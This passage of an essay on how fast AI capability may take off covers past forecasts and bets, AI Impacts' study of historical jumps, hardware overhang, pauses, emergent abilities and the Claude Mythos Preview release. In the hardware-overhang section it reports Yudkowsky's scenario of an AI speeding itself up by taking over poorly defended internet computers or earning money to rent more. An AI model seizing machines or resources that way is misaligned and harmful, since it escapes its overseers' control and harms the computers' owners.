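Hanson's emphasis on hardware and content has held up well. AI improved as developers spent far more on compute and data, and several companies now have models of similar ability. His views on method have held up less well. He respected Cyc, a project to give a computer a large stock of knowledge, but the systems that succeeded learned for themselves from enormous amounts of text. He also expected new architectures to contribute little, but the switch to Transformers may account for much of the efficiency gained since 2012.

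Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods would matter more than Hanson thought. But he also suspected that a correctly designed midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. That may be true, but nobody has found such a design, and the largest training runs now use more than 10²⁶ operations.

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month, or possibly an hour. AI has now been mediocre at it for more than a year, which supports Christiano, who had predicted such a period. But this evidence is not conclusive, because AI systems still cannot do the most important parts of the research by themselves, and Yudkowsky expected the jump to come once they could.

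It is too early to judge either man's forecast for the world economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano expected several years of obvious transformation. So far, intermediate AI has transformed some companies' revenues but not world output. Yudkowsky had argued that regulation would keep such systems from mattering much. That may prove true of housing and medicine, but it was not true of programming, where customers could start using AI at once.

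Yudkowsky won the one clear bet between him and Christiano. They gave odds on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had reached gold, and Christiano later conceded.

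Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, an observer who had trusted the two equally could now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano thought a smaller shift was reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully. He had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. A comment in the other thread, apparently also by Christiano, puts the probability of a fast takeoff, by his four-year definition, at 40 to 50 percent.

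But Christiano thought the bet was little evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Although progress was faster than he had forecast, a slightly worse system came first, as he would expect. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before AI reached gold.

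### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides of this debate appeal to history. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies jump. It measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

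The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It counted any jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it. Just over half the trends contained some jump, and 12 of them, or 32 percent, contained one that was both large and clear. Ten events were responsible for all of these:

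| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Replaced ships again after the first cable failed |
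| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten a distant city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory and a very valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge investment and a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Long range requires high speed |
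| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of materials |

The reasons come mostly from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and many are tentative. No single cause explains all ten jumps, but several involve a fast-improving technology that could not compete until it passed some threshold, and by then it was far ahead. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft needed another 16 years to gain the range and kept getting faster in that time, so the first to fly the route non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner.

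Someone watching the right trend, which for missiles was the speed of rockets, could have predicted jumps of this kind. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane.

Some of the jumps also had much less effect than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper at first.

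AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 32 percent is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate for technology in general. Large, clear jumps accounted for only about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's 2012 result in image recognition did not stand out enough from earlier results to count as such a jump, though the comparison used only two years of competition data.

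The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years early when measured against that steeper curve. Likewise, an apparent jump in AI could be part of an acceleration that was already under way.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them rarer in fields that already move quickly. In the thousand years before 1945, explosives became only about four times as powerful by weight, so a small improvement could equal centuries of progress. If effective compute in AI grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would require a ten-billion-fold gain, which is very hard to imagine. But even a two-year jump in AI would be a hundredfold gain, and it could matter much more than the Paris Gun did.

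### Spare hardware

A hardware overhang is computing power that existing software cannot use well but that a new discovery could suddenly put to use. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that computers had run far ahead of AI theory, so getting the theory right might cause a huge, sudden jump in AI capability. He also described how a slowly improving AI might speed up by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or earning enough to rent a great many. He thought that even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, that would be a considerable speed-up.

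A modern example needs no hacking. Suppose a laboratory owns a million H100s and needs ten to run one AI researcher, so it can run 100,000. Someone then discovers a method that cuts the compute per researcher 100-fold. Once the laboratory has trained and installed the new model, it can run ten million researchers without buying more chips or building power stations.

At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips would take almost five years to grow 100-fold. But software also improves in ordinary years. If it usually cuts the compute needed per researcher to a third each year, the two trends together multiply the number of researchers 7.8-fold a year, and the discovery is worth about 2.2 years of normal progress. Research would speed up much less than 100-fold, because the new researchers would partly duplicate each other's work. With the median value that Davidson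 and Houlden use for parallel labour, it would go about four times as fast, or less if a shortage of experiments held it back.

The standard reply is that competition uses up spare hardware before much of it accumulates. Chips are expensive, so their owners constantly look for ways to get more out of them. A laboratory that finds a twofold saving adopts it at once rather than waiting for a hundredfold one, so most of a large gain should arrive in steps. Chips also don't appear to be sitting idle. According to Todd, the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30 percent a year, but it rose sharply in early 2026.

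This reply works well for idle chips but less well for chips running inefficient software, because developers can't compete for a gain they don't know about. The chess experiments with modern software on a 1994 chip show that such an overhang can be large. Yet programmers closed that gap through years of small improvements, and the ratings that AI Impacts studied show no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. A large overhang could produce a sudden jump only if the missing software arrived all at once.

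#### What a pause would do

The same reasoning appears in arguments about pausing AI development. If governments stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips, developers could use the accumulated chips as soon as the pause ended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that developing AGI sooner would make a slow takeoff more likely because less spare compute would have built up.

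Suppose training compute normally grows 5-fold a year and a pause lasts two years. Without the pause, the largest training run would have grown 25-fold in that time. If chip production keeps to its recent trend, the stock of chips grows 6.8-fold during the pause. The first run afterwards could then be about seven times as large as the last run before the pause, or somewhat more if the developer trained for longer or used a greater share of its chips. That would be a bigger step than usual, and people would have no intermediate models to study.

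The jump in training compute after a two-year pause would only recover growth missed during the pause. Compute would still be below the level it would have reached without the pause, and researchers would have had two fewer years to test their ideas at scale. So a pause would probably delay powerful AI and make its arrival more abrupt.

How much more abrupt a pause would make later progress depends on what the pause covers. Companies that could not train new models would expect less revenue and might buy fewer chips, though they would still need some to serve existing customers. If the pause also limited chip production, hardly any overhang would build up. If it allowed small experiments, untested algorithms could build up alongside the chips.

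### Thresholds in ability

Even when compute and efficiency rise smoothly, a particular ability can appear abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores rose sharply.

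Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in ability come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets no credit for a sum unless every digit is right, its score stays near zero while its accuracy on each digit steadily improves. When they gave partial credit, much of the improvement looked gradual. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent leaps came from two kinds of all-or-nothing scoring. They also produced apparent leaps in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

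This explains many of the leaps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right measure in practice, because a program that is 90 percent correct is of little use to a customer who needs one that works.

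Whether takeoff is sudden depends mainly on whether many abilities cross their thresholds at about the same time. If different tasks become possible at different times, average performance still rises smoothly, and AI takes over research gradually. Progress has followed this pattern so far, with coding well ahead of the judgement needed to choose experiments. Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden jump requires one ability that makes most of the others possible, and he suggested the ability to do AI theory as researchers do.

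Another candidate for a sudden jump is the ability to plan and correct one's own mistakes. Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system that can manage a project for several weeks should be able to manage one for several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people do not work like this, since a junior programmer who can add a major feature to a program does not automatically know how to direct a project with a million lines of code. If long projects require new skills at each stage, improvement should continue in steps.

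### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal capability index, it gained about six months' worth of progress in those two months. Even if the index is taken at face value, the model arrived only about four months ahead of trend, while AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress. A large step between two consecutive models might still be an early sign of something bigger.

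The model was well above the trend line for Anthropic's own models, but outside estimates put it roughly on the trend line of the public Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes models from OpenAI and Google. The outside estimates were made by converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale, so the two results are not independent. They differ mainly in which other models are included in the comparison. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so the model may have been an unusually large advance for the company but a normal one for the industry.

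Todd also suspects an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. By a rough calculation, this could be enough. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the public index. Five times the compute would therefore add about ten points, more than the seven to eight that Anthropic gained in six months at its old rate.

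However, the price is only a rough guide to the model's size, and the size is only a rough guide to its training compute. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the training run took about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest runs. Todd's explanation could still be right, because a run that is normal for the industry can be a big increase for one company. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later in its cheaper Opus line, gives his explanation some support because it was back on the company's old trend.

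AI's help with the research is a less likely explanation for this step. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, though it kept the details secret. Todd's arithmetic also supports this. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview itself made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, whereas the step implied progress three times as fast. The weaker models Anthropic had while developing Mythos Preview presumably helped less.

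A single large training run cannot explain the doubled pace that METR found in October. METR was confident that the doubling did not come from faster growth in training compute. Mythos Preview was probably an early point on that steeper trend, and its extra size made the change look more sudden than it was.
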